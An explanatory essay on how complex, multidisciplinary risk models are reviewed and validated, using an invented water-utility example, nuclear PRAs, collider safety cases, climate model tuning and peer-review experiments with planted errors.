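# Reviewing and Validating Complex Risk Models Across Disciplines

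## What a complex risk model is and what it means to review one

A risk model is a set of linked assumptions and calculations that estimates how likely a harm is and how large it would be. Engineers build risk models for reactors and dams, epidemiologists for outbreaks, and banks for loan losses. In the last few years, researchers have begun to build them for harms from artificial intelligence. Safety engineering defines a risk as a scenario together with its likelihood and consequences. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) takes this definition from a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick. Building a risk model therefore involves laying out the steps that lead from a source of danger to a harm and assigning numbers to their likelihood and consequences.

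Large risk models combine parts from many fields. A reactor study needs plant operators, specialists in human error, physicists who study heat and water flow, civil engineers and geologists, according to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Each expert can check their own part, but no one's field covers faults in how the parts fit together, which makes such models hard to review.

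### A small worked example

Suppose a city water company wants to know the risk that intruders will break into its computers and overdose the water supply with a treatment chemical. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Quantity | Value | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 20 | Security staff, from their logs |
| Step 1: intruders reach the control system | 0.1 | Computer security specialist |
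| Step 2: they push the dose past the safe limit before an automatic cut-out acts | 0.2 | Process engineer |
| Step 3: the water reaches customers before staff notice | 0.05 | Specialist in human error |
| Loss if all three steps succeed | $300 million | Network engineer and health economist |

All three steps must succeed, so the probabilities multiply:

20 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.02 successful attacks per year

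0.02 × $300 million = $6 million expected loss per year

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the same template for AI-assisted crime: how often someone starts the sequence, the chance that the whole sequence succeeds, and the harm if it does. The 0.02 attacks per year is an average, so attacks need not come exactly fifty years apart. If they arrive at random, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is about 18%.

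Each row of the table is a component, a part that one discipline could build and check alone. Its parameters are the numbers it needs, whether measured or judged. An interface is the place where one component's output becomes another's input, with its units, definitions and assumptions. The $300 million figure depends on an interface where the network engineer's estimate of 30,000 people affected is multiplied by the economist's price of $10,000 per case. If the engineer counted everyone who drank the water and the economist priced only people who fell ill, the product is meaningless, though each did sound work. Some of this is a matter of record-keeping. NASA's standard for models and simulations (2024) requires units and coordinate frames to be recorded, which it had previously only recommended.

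The three steps can be drawn as an event tree, a diagram that starts from one event and branches at each success or failure after it. Of the 20 attempts in an average year, 18 end at the first step, 1.6 at the cut-out and 0.38 when staff notice, and 0.02 reach customers. A fault tree starts from a failure and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. The cut-out's 0.2 probability of failure might come from a fault tree. If intruders have a 0.12 probability of fooling its sensor and an independent 0.09 probability of switching it off, the probability that at least one method works is 1 − 0.88 × 0.91, or about 0.2.

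Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is the general method of breaking an accident into steps, giving each a probability and combining them into an overall risk. The nuclear industry has used it since the first full reactor study in 1975. A real PRA contains thousands of sequences of steps, and analysts add up those that lead to the same outcome. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* divides the work into three levels. Level 1 estimates how often the reactor core suffers damage, Level 2 how much radioactive material then escapes, and Level 3 the illness and economic loss that follow. Uncertainty grows from each level to the next.

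The company's logs record the number of attempts, but they can't be used to estimate the chance that staff miss an overdose, because intruders have never caused one. The builders therefore use expert elicitation, a structured way of obtaining probabilities from specialists where data are lacking. In the procedure that Murray and colleagues follow, experts first estimate alone, then discuss their answers as a group and revise them, and the organisers combine the revised estimates. For each number, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. This format is meant to curb overconfidence.

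Monte Carlo simulation carries those ranges through to the answer. A computer draws a value for each parameter from its range, multiplies the values, stores the result and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose the 90% range for the number of attempts and for each of the three probabilities runs from a third of the table's value to three times it, with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the four errors are independent, the 90% range for successful attacks runs from about 0.002 to 0.18 per year. The mean is near 0.05, well above the original 0.02, because the distribution has a long upper tail. If the same optimism or pessimism shifts all four estimates together, the range widens to between 0.0002 and 1.6. The width of the range therefore depends on a judgement about how the parameters are related. Murray and colleagues partly account for this by drawing all the parameters in a run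 from one expert, which keeps an optimist's answers together.

### Four ways for it to be wrong

The simplest error is a mistake in calculation. For example, someone might miscopy a spreadsheet formula so that it multiplies by the third step twice. The answer would then drop to 0.001 attacks per year and the expected loss to $300,000. The written description of the risk model would still be correct, but the spreadsheet wouldn't match it.

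A wrong parameter is a different kind of error. The process engineer took 0.2 from a manufacturer's tests of a newer cut-out, but the right figure for the old one in this plant is 0.6. The correct results are then 0.06 attacks per year and $18 million.

A structural error is a fault in what the risk model includes or how its parts connect. Suppose that five of the twenty attempts each year come from skilled crews and the other fifteen from amateurs who would fail at every step. The crews succeed at the three steps with probabilities 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2. Averaged over all twenty attempts, these come to exactly 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, so every specialist reported a correct number. But anyone who gets past the first step is skilled, and from there on only the crews' figures apply:

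5 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 successful attacks per year

That is sixteen times the original answer, with an attack about every three years instead of every fifty and an expected loss of $96 million a year, even though no component contains a mistake.

Murray and colleagues note that experts who estimate narrow sub-steps may each picture a different mechanism, so their combined estimates may not describe any coherent scenario. Most current AI risk models also treat their parameters as independent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, calls that assumption rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is useful for writing malware is probably useful for evading detection too. Checking every pair of parameters for dependence soon becomes laborious, since five parameters make ten pairs and ten make forty-five.

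Leaving something out is also a structural error. The water company's event tree has no branch for an employee with a grudge, who would not need to break in. Murray and colleagues set the allowance for such unlisted routes to zero to keep their first version simple, and acknowledge that they have not covered every path. Nuclear analysts have later had to add whole branches that a more accurate pump failure rate would not have revealed. Siu and colleagues describe how detailed fire scenarios entered PRAs only after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. They also describe a later French study, which showed that the risk of core damage with a reactor shut down or at low power could, in some conditions, rival the risk at full power.

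The fourth kind of error is in the background theory. The example assumes that the chemical does no harm below a "safe limit". If harm rises in proportion to dose, starting from zero, then the smaller overdoses that the cut-out interrupts also make people ill, but the event tree counts them as safe outcomes. Better estimates cannot fix this, because the event tree classifies the outcomes wrongly. If everyone on the team learned the same toxicology, nobody's figures will look odd. When the calculated risk is tiny, the chance of such an error may exceed it.

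Sensitivity analysis, which means changing inputs or assumptions to see how far the result moves, helps mainly with parameters. In a model that only multiplies its inputs, like this one, tripling any input triples the answer, so the parameter with the widest range deserves the most attention. Varying all five inputs will not reveal the effect of the skilled crews unless the analyst also varies the assumption that the steps are independent.

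### Who checks, and with what in hand

Verification and validation are tasks, whereas peer review and independent review are arrangements for who examines the work. Either type of review may include a lot of verification and validation or only a little.

Verification means checking that the calculations and code do what the risk model's description says. The checker needs both the description and the code. In the example, verification would find the doubled third step but not the other three errors, because the spreadsheet implements those as described.

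Validation means checking that the risk model represents the world well enough for its intended use. The intended use matters, and the US Defense Department's definition, which AcqNotes' *Verification Validation and Accreditation* reproduces, also includes it. Suppose the company is considering an alarm that would halve the chance of staff missing an overdose. The alarm halves the risk whether the starting point is 0.02 or 0.32, so the version with the structural error is good enough to show the alarm's proportional effect. But that version is useless for deciding whether to buy the alarm, because it puts the benefit at $3 million a year when the true figure is $48 million. An alarm costing $10 million a year would look like a waste of money.

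The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies, divides the validation of bank models into three parts: assessing whether the design and assumptions are sound, comparing outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring performance as conditions change. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, whereas the UK Government's *Quality assuring analysis* extends verification and validation to back-of-napkin sums. A British official who drew up the water company's table would therefore have to check it. I think the British approach is better, because even a five-line product can hide a lot.

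Journal peer review usually gives a referee a manuscript and sometimes the data. Referees seldom run the code, and they reach the authors only through the editor. A referee who knows water plants might question the 0.2. If the manuscript mentions that the three probabilities are averages over all attackers, a referee might spot the structural error. Anyone with a calculator could find the slip in a case this small, but not from the printed text of a model with thousands of sequences.

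Independent review is examination of a risk model by people who did not build it and do not gain from its conclusion. These reviewers may get as much as the text, the data, the code and access to the builders, and the access may matter most. A reviewer can find out about the skilled crews by asking the builders which attackers they had in mind, and the answer may not be written down anywhere. The Federal Reserve calls the ideal "effective challenge", which requires expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to force a change. The Federal Reserve also acknowledges in its guidance that a bank buying a risk model from a vendor may not get the underlying code, data or methodology, in which case its independent reviewers may see little more than a journal referee does.

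| Check | What the checker has | Slip in calculation | Wrong parameter | Structural error | Wrong background theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Description and code | Yes | No | No | No |
| Validation | Description, data, records of the real system | Sometimes | Yes, where records exist | If someone tests the steps together | Seldom |
| Journal peer review | Manuscript, sometimes data | Rarely | If a referee knows the equipment | If the text gives it away | If a referee holds a rival theory |
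| Independent review with full access | Text, data, code, builders | Yes, by rerunning the code | Yes, where records exist | Best chance | If a reviewer comes from outside the shared theory |

The last column needs a caveat because reviewers with no financial interest in a model may still have learned toxicology from the same textbook as its builders, and so may share their assumptions.

### Why nobody can score it like a weather forecast

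If a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about thirty of them. A reviewer can identify a bad forecaster by comparing a year or two of forecasts with the actual weather, without knowing how the forecasts were made.

The water company has no such test. Suppose ten years pass without a successful attack. The probability of this is 99% if the true rate is 0.001 per year, 82% if it is 0.02, 55% if it is 0.06 and 4% if it is 0.32. The record would be strong evidence against the last rate but would barely distinguish the other three. For a disaster a thousand times rarer, with each rate divided by a thousand, a decade without one is more than 99% likely at all four rates. Ten years of records could not reveal even a sixteenfold error.

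Reactors are closer to that second case. US plants had one core-damage accident, at Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years of operation. From that record alone, Siu and colleagues calculate a 90% range for the yearly frequency of about 1 in 100,000 to 80 in 100,000. Recent PRAs of US plants have a median of about 5 in 100,000. If that had been the risk in all 3,840 reactor-years, the chance of at least one accident would have been about 17%, so the single accident doesn't confirm or refute the PRAs. Pooling the record also treats all plants as alike, although they differ in design and have changed over the years. Siu and colleagues point out that the next accident would not prove a PRA right by following its most likely sequence, or necessarily prove it wrong by following an unlikely one. They recommend comparing the accident's causes with those in the PRA.

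Single components such as pumps and valves fail often enough to leave statistics, and when the NRC compared such records with the failure rates in earlier PRAs, it found them generally consistent. The water company can likewise trip its cut-out a hundred times and count the failures. Analysts can also check some whole risk models against past events, and Jackson and colleagues give flood models as an example. They see no equivalent for AI catastrophes, which have not happened and which the modelling is meant to help prevent. They suggest testing parts of the model instead, for instance with trials that measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers complete a task. Such a trial could correct the probability of one step, but it would not show whether multiplying that probability by the others makes sense.

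Comparison with outcomes, one of the bank regulators' three parts of validation, is largely impossible for a whole risk model, so validation has to rely more on judging the model's design. Siu and colleagues give three grounds for the NRC's confidence in its PRAs: the data and research behind the small parts, the formal and informal reviews before and during use, and the inspections and studies of near-accidents that have exposed faults in earlier versions. Data on small parts cannot show whether the parts fit together, and near-accidents cannot be scheduled. Reviewers therefore have to do much of the checking that is done for a weather forecast by scoring it against outcomes.

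## Why errors survive in models made of many parts

If a risk model can't be tested against recorded outcomes, its answer is only as good as the reasoning behind it. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) worked out what this implies for disasters with very small calculated probabilities. All three were at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity as a whole.

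### The chance that the argument is wrong

Let X mean that the catastrophe happens, and A that the argument behind the estimate is sound. A safety report can supply only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if its own argument holds. Anyone deciding what to do needs P(X), which also covers the case where the argument fails:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Take a report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it one chance in a thousand of a serious flaw. The reader also thinks the catastrophe unlikely even if there is a flaw, and again settles on one in a thousand. Then:

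P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so if the catastrophe did happen, by far the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the report. The same calculation applies to a report that calls an event impossible, because only the first term becomes zero.

Ord and colleagues accept that a flawed argument can overstate a danger as well as understate it, but an estimate of one in a billion can hardly go lower, so nearly any correction raises it. No argument can rule out its own failure, but they point out that adding a second, independent argument reduces the chance that all the arguments are flawed. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, both fail one time in a million, provided the flaws are unrelated. However, separate teams often make the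 same mistakes.

They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the report's figure should be kept, the 10% chance that it is right raises the estimate to about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

The weak point is P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which nobody can measure. If the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is one in ten, the total is one in ten thousand. If the second figure is one in a million instead, the total is two in a billion, and the correction for a possible flaw hardly matters. Bad arguments for true conclusions are common, so finding a flaw in a safety case does not necessarily make the danger likely.

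The effect of a possible model error also depends on the size of the reported risk. Adding 0.001 percentage points doubles a risk of 0.001% but raises a risk of 10% only to 10.001%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* disaster, points out that the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are far from tiny. Suppose an AI risk model gives 5% and a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is badly flawed. If the true risk in that case is zero, the overall estimate falls to 3.5%. If it is 20%, the estimate rises to 9.5%. The possibility of a flaw is therefore a reason to trust the 5% less, but it doesn't show whether to raise or lower it.

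### Theory, model and calculation

To judge P(A), Ord and colleagues split the argument into three. The theory is the background knowledge, such as the law of gravity. The model is the simplified picture of the case at hand: for an asteroid, its position, speed and mass, and a decision about whether to include the other planets. The calculation turns the model into a number. If T, M and C mean that each is in order, then:

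P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

The theory and the model only need to be adequate for their purpose. For example, Newtonian mechanics is adequate for the asteroid but not for an electron's orbit. In terms of the four errors in the water company's risk model, "model" here covers both wrong parameters and structural errors.

Physicists have made mistakes at each level. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He didn't know about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat, so his theory was inadequate. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had an adequate theory, but their model was too narrow. Because they neglected the contribution of lithium-7, they expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

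Ord and colleagues gathered error rates for calculations from several fields. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1–2% of cases, even though lives are at stake. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying mistakes. Audits found errors in about 88% of working spreadsheets. Based on the dosing figures, they suggest that one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess for people who estimate risks. At that rate, a spreadsheet with 2,100 formulas has an 88% chance of containing at least one error.

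Retractions give one estimate of how often whole papers are flawed. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues estimated in 2007 that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones.

Retraction rates and spreadsheet audits give only indirect evidence about P(not A) for a risk assessment. Retraction rates understate how often arguments are flawed because journals leave many flawed papers unretracted, while spreadsheet audits overstate it because many errors don't change the conclusion. Still, a value of one in a thousand looks too low for a long argument that combines several fields.

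### The collider reports

Ord and colleagues tested their reasoning on two particle accelerators, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN. Some people feared that collisions there might create black holes or strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that would convert the whole planet into the same kind of matter. The main argument for safety was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe, many at much higher energies, without destroying the Moon or the visible stars.

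In 1999, Dar, De Rujula and colleagues estimated the risk of a catastrophe at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation. Their derivation takes about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, more than a million times their bound.

In 2005 the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the RHIC's safety case, which was that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. If such disasters were common, observers would exist only on the planets that had escaped, and they would see what we see. The RHIC had by then been running for five years on this flawed safety case. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the flaw and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. For the formula, it matters both that P(not A) was clearly not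 negligible and that repairing the argument did not reveal any danger.

For the LHC, Giddings and Mangano (2008) built their black-hole analysis in layers. First, several different theories imply that any black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they didn't evaporate, they could be dangerous only if they shed their electric charge quickly, which current physics makes unlikely. If they did shed it quickly, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Giddings and Mangano published no probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which applies the same worry about flawed estimates to court cases, Mangano mentioned figures below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. Human reasoning is not reliable enough to support a probability that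 small.

Ord and colleagues instead worked backwards from an acceptable number of deaths. Using illustrative numbers, they supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people at stake, P(X|not A) × P(not A) must then stay below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they knew of no argument that it was. They praised the layered analysis for its thoroughness but concluded that it should not be treated as final. They said that taking it further would need an interdisciplinary group, because the missing quantities lie outside theoretical physics.

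### How soundness decays with size

If a risk model has 20 components, each 95% likely to be sound, and errors occur independently, the chance that all 20 are sound is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

| Components | All sound, at 95% each | All sound, at 99% each | Pairs of components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 10 |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 45 |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 190 |
| 40 | 13% | 67% | 780 |

If a model has 20 components, each must be about 99.7% likely to be sound for the whole model to be 95% likely to be sound. Specialists who miss one fault in 20 would have to improve to missing about one in 390.

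This also assumes that the components fail independently. If they all drew on one data set and failed only when it was bad, the whole model could be sound 95% of the time, but any failure would affect every component at once. "Sound" has to mean free of errors large enough to change the conclusion, since no large risk model would qualify under a stricter definition.

The last column of the table counts pairs because any two components or parameters may depend on each other. For example, two safeguards that each fail one time in ten will both fail one time in a hundred if their failures are unrelated, but one time in ten if every failure comes from a power cut that disables both. A reviewer who checks the two failure rates separately will find them correct in either case. If each pair in a model has a 1% chance of a hidden dependence that matters, a model with ten parameters has a 36% chance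 of containing at least one, and a model with twenty has an 85% chance.

One way to include dependencies in a risk model is to use a Bayesian network, which combines a diagram of which variables influence which with probabilities for each combination. Jackson and colleagues prefer these networks to simpler cyber-risk methods that treat variables as independent or nearly so, but warn that the probabilities become hard to supply as the network grows. Ten yes-or-no variables need ten probabilities if they are independent, but 1,023 if any variable may depend on any other. To keep the work manageable, someone who understands the variables at both ends of each link has to decide which links to leave out.

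### Meanings that change at an interface

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because Lockheed Martin software produced output in imperial units and the NASA software that received it was written for metric units. Ord and colleagues class this as a calculation error, but it was also an interface fault, since each program could have been internally consistent. Good labelling of units prevents this kind of fault.

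Labels don't catch an error when two parts of a model use the same units but mean different things by the value. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) describes a case from groundwater studies. Hydraulic conductivity measures how easily water passes through rock. Field workers usually measure it at a small scale, while a groundwater model needs one value for a block that may be metres or kilometres across. The small-scale measurements don't simply add up to the block's value, and the relation between them is generally unknown. For example, most of the water may flow through a crack that none of the samples include. The model can therefore be wrong even when the measurements are right for the samples and the equations are right for the block.

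The meaning of "estimate" can shift in the same way, since some specialists give their best guess and others lean towards caution. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt points out that scientists who use a colleague's result also rely on the colleague's trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers (his argument is summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*). If five specialists each triple their figure to be safe, and the risk model multiplies the five figures, the result is 243 times too high. Each specialist could defend the padding as good practice in their field, and the person who multiplies the figures may not know about it.

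### Nobody to vouch for the whole

In 2014, the philosophers Eric Winsberg, Bryce Huebner and Rebecca Kukla asked who is accountable for what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports as "radically collaborative research", in which people from different fields produce one result by methods that are mostly opaque to one another. Nobody can vouch for the integrity of the whole result, only for their own part. One reply is that differences in standards will cancel out, as errors do when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox. The three philosophers accept that this may be good enough for reliability but deny that it settles who is accountable.

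The reply is weak for risk models, even on reliability. Errors cancel in a crowd because many people answer the same question and someone takes the average. In a risk model, each specialist answers a different question and the answers feed into one another. An error in the toxicology cancels only if someone else happens to err in the opposite direction.

In *Author TBD* (2012), Kukla described decentralised, interdisciplinary medical research as, in an important sense, unauthored. Several journals and guidelines have proposed naming one researcher as guarantor, who takes responsibility for the entire paper. *Responsibility for scientific misconduct in collaborative papers* asks whether anyone can be fully responsible when no one took part in all of the work. *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science* gives a more modest rule, that at least some authors should make sure questions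 about any part of the paper are investigated and resolved, including parts they did not work on.

These proposals mainly concern misconduct and credit, but the modest rule suits risk models well. A guarantor who doesn't know toxicology can still insist that a toxicologist look into a doubt about the dose. But someone else has to raise that doubt, and an error at an interface between parts of the model may never lead anyone to raise one.

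### Faults tuned away

A fault in one component can go unnoticed because builders adjust another to compensate. The best-studied case is climate modelling, where a global model joins components for air, ocean, ice and land. Many processes, such as cloud formation, are too small to calculate directly, so modellers represent them with simplified formulas. They then adjust, or tune, the parameters of these formulas until the whole model's output matches observations.

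Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* (2010), argued that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to trace a complex climate model's successes and failures to particular parts. They gave three causes. The components interact while the model runs, so its behaviour is not the sum of their separate results. Programmers add makeshift fixes, known as kludges, to improve the current model's performance. Later components depend on those fixes, which makes the fixes hard to remove. Lenhard and Winsberg call this holism, because the model can be tested only as a whole.

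Tuning also helps errors survive. Lenhard (2016) explains in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* that modellers judge a parameter for moisture uptake by its effect on a result such as total cloud cover, while holding the other parameters fixed. Every model contains gaps and bugs, and the adjustment makes them offset one another. A typical cloud scheme has more than two dozen such parameters, and most have no clear physical meaning that a specialist could check.

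Suppose a factory has ten leaks a year, two caused by valves and eight by operators. Its risk model attributes eight to valves and two to operators, so the total matches the record even though both parts are wrong. The owners then install valves that never leak and expect two leaks the next year, but they have eight, all caused by operators.

O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, thinks that Lenhard and Winsberg overstate the problem, because climate scientists do trace errors. When a model at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research ran too hot with new emissions data, a team there ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and traced the change mainly to how the model produced clouds around airborne particles. Lenhard and Winsberg admit that modellers have tracked down some errors. O'Loughlin observes that if they reply that nobody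 can say exactly how much the clouds contributed, then no diagnosis could ever count against their view.

O'Loughlin has the stronger argument about climate models. People who know a model well can trace an error in it, though slowly. Errors are harder to find in risk models for rare disasters. The climate team could see that an output was wrong, but with no record of catastrophes to compare against, builders of disaster models may have only their own expectations to tune towards. Ord and colleagues call this danger expectation bias. An advocate who expects a technology to be safe, or a protester who expects it to be dangerous, may stop looking for faults once the answer seems right.

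### Checks that one field has and another lacks

Tegmark and Bostrom found their correction by asking whether observers could have existed to see a different result. Anyone who works on selection effects routinely asks this, but the physicists who wrote and used the RHIC's safety case were not in the habit of doing so, despite their skill in physics.

Statisticians routinely hold back some data to catch a tuned model. In cross-validation, they fit the model to part of the data, test it on the rest, and repeat this with different splits. In *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science*, Steele and Werndl (2016) examined a climate example in which modellers used the same data to calibrate and confirm a model. They argue that some such double use is acceptable by the standards of classical statistics, though cross-validation preserves much of the ordinary intuition against it.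 A climate modeller and a statistician could therefore disagree about how much the same good fit proves.

Different fields may also use one name for different checks. Some hydrologists tune a groundwater model to half of their data, compare it with the other half and call the second step "verification". Oreskes and colleagues report that the comparison usually fails, and the modellers then tune again. To a programmer, "verified" suggests that someone has checked the code. Nordstrom (2012) finds that the usual sense of "validation" is common in engineering and useful in law but contrary to scientific practice. Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists considered validation essential and others considered it impossible. A team that receives a component certified as "validated" may skip a check that nobody has done.

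AI risk models share this difficulty because they draw on several research traditions. Jackson and colleagues identify five and judge none sufficient alone. Nuclear risk assessment assumes that analysts can list the ways a system may fail, which is more realistic for a reactor than for a general-purpose AI system. Cybersecurity methods assume human attackers whose behaviour is fairly stable. A specialist from either field could apply its standard checks correctly without questioning an assumption that doesn't hold for AI.

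### What no test can prove

Even a perfect team of reviewers could not prove that a risk model is true. Oreskes and colleagues argue that this is a matter of logic, because proof is possible only in a closed system, where nothing outside the description can affect the result. A mathematical system can be closed, but a groundwater basin is open because its parameters are incompletely known and its future conditions may differ from its past.

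A correct model's predictions will match observations, but a match doesn't show that the model is correct, because a different one might fit equally well. Two wrong assumptions may also cancel each other out, often undetectably. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that checked groundwater models after the forecast period had passed. None of the models had forecast accurately. Some of the builders had misunderstood the system, and others had not anticipated later changes. Several had calibrated their models on records too short to show the normal range of conditions.

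Oreskes and colleagues write in their abstract that it is impossible to verify or validate numerical models of natural systems, but by "verify" they mean establish truth. Reviewers can still check that code matches its description and judge whether a risk model is good enough for a particular decision. They warn about how such judgments are made, using the example of a proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada. Analysts working on the site counted a model as adequate if it helped show compliance with federal regulations, which leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. The analysts' plan even began validation with a strategy for demonstrating compliance, which presupposes that the site complies. Oreskes and colleagues recommend using neutral words to report how well a model fits instead of declaring it valid. A reviewer of a risk model can do the same by listing the faults found, the tests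 tried and the parts nobody examined.

### The case for a simpler model

When a risk model has grown too large for anyone to understand, making it smaller may be a better remedy than adding reviewers. Reviewers cost money, miss many errors even when they know some are there, and may share the builders' assumptions. If each component has a 95% chance of being sound, five components are all sound 77% of the time, compared with 36% for twenty, and there are 10 pairs to examine instead of 190. One person can read a model that small, rerun it in an afternoon and take responsibility for it. Faults are also easier to find when there are few parameters to adjust. Extra detail can itself mislead, since a thousand guessed inputs look more scientific than five. Outside reviewers of the US government's bioterrorism assessment thought it too complex and urged its builders to simplify it.

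Climate science offers some support for this view. Pacchetti, Jebeile and Thompson (2024) argue in *For a Pluralism of Climate Modeling Strategies* that the pursuit of ever more detailed global models has drawn in research and funding that would do more good spread over several approaches. The collider debate offers more support. Theories of strange matter disagreed widely about its stability and charge, and anyone building a detailed risk model would have had to choose among them. With the cosmic-ray argument, physicists could mostly avoid that choice by checking whether similar collisions had already occurred in nature without causing harm.

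But this arithmetic overstates the advantage of a small risk model. If its builders merge twenty components into five, each new one replaces four old ones, so its chance of being sound is nearer 0.95⁴, or 81%, and the chance that all five are sound is again 36%. The dependencies between the old components also remain, and whoever supplies the merged number has to account for them mentally. A smaller model is more likely to be sound only if its builders drop components that don't affect the decision, and identifying those takes knowledge of the subject.

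Some of the worst errors also come from leaving things out. The Castle Bravo designers' model left out the contribution of one isotope. The water company's risk model used only five numbers and was wrong by a factor of sixteen. Correcting it meant distinguishing skilled attackers from amateurs. Oreskes and colleagues note that there is little evidence that simple accounts are more likely to be true than complex ones.

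Simplicity therefore helps most with slips, tuning and accountability, and least with omissions and hidden dependencies. Builders of a large risk model can get much of the benefit by also building a small one. If the results of a one-page calculation and a twenty-component model differ by a factor of ten, someone has to find out why, and may find a fault in either.

### Which errors need several disciplines

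A single programmer could have found many of these errors without an interdisciplinary panel. A programmer with both specifications could have caught the Mars orbiter's unit mismatch. The same is true of errors in copied formulas and of a bug that made Java's standard search routine fail only on very long lists. But that bug went unnoticed for nine years, so an error that one programmer could find may survive for a long time.

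| Error | Who could find it |
|---|---|
| Miscopied formula, coding bug, mismatched units | One careful programmer with the code and specifications |
| Wrong failure rate for a pump | One specialist with the records |
| Lithium-7 left out at Castle Bravo | Another nuclear physicist |
| Small-scale rock measurements used for large blocks | A field geologist and a groundwater modeller, together |
| Two parameters that rise and fall together | Someone who understands both, or specialists in each comparing notes |
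| Padded estimates multiplied together | The specialists, once each has explained what their number means |
| Survival treated as plain evidence of safety | A physicist working with someone who studies selection effects |
| Kelvin's missing source of heat | Nobody, until the discovery of radioactivity |

Some structural errors can be caught within a single discipline. A second physicist, for example, could have questioned the treatment of lithium-7. A review needs several disciplines when each specialist's work is correct by the standards of their own field and the error is in how the parts relate. A second expert from a field already on the team would then mostly repeat a check that the component has already passed.

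## Experiments with planted errors

After an ordinary review, nobody knows how many errors the reviewers missed. Researchers can find out by planting errors in a piece of work, sending it to reviewers and counting how many they report. Most of these experiments have used scientific papers or spreadsheets, and one small test used an AI risk model. The experiments measure how many errors a single careful reader catches and how many more a second or third reader finds.

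### Reviewers at a medical journal

*Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers* (Godlee, 1998) reported a trial at the *British Medical Journal*. Godlee and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper that the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who replied found a median of two errors. 16% found none, and nobody found more than five. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a difference.

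*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports a larger trial, which tested whether training would help by randomly assigning BMJ reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught course or no training. The reviewers received three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) later gave the error counts for the trial's 607 reviewers. Between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review. On average they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. Training had only a slight effect. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, reached much the same conclusion after examining ten studies of reviewer training.

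Reviewers may have missed some errors because they stopped looking early. A journal mainly needs to know whether to publish, so a reviewer who finds two fatal flaws can recommend rejection and stop there. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the reviewers who didn't recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. The error that reviewers caught most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who rejected a paper noticed it, compared with under 40% of the others.

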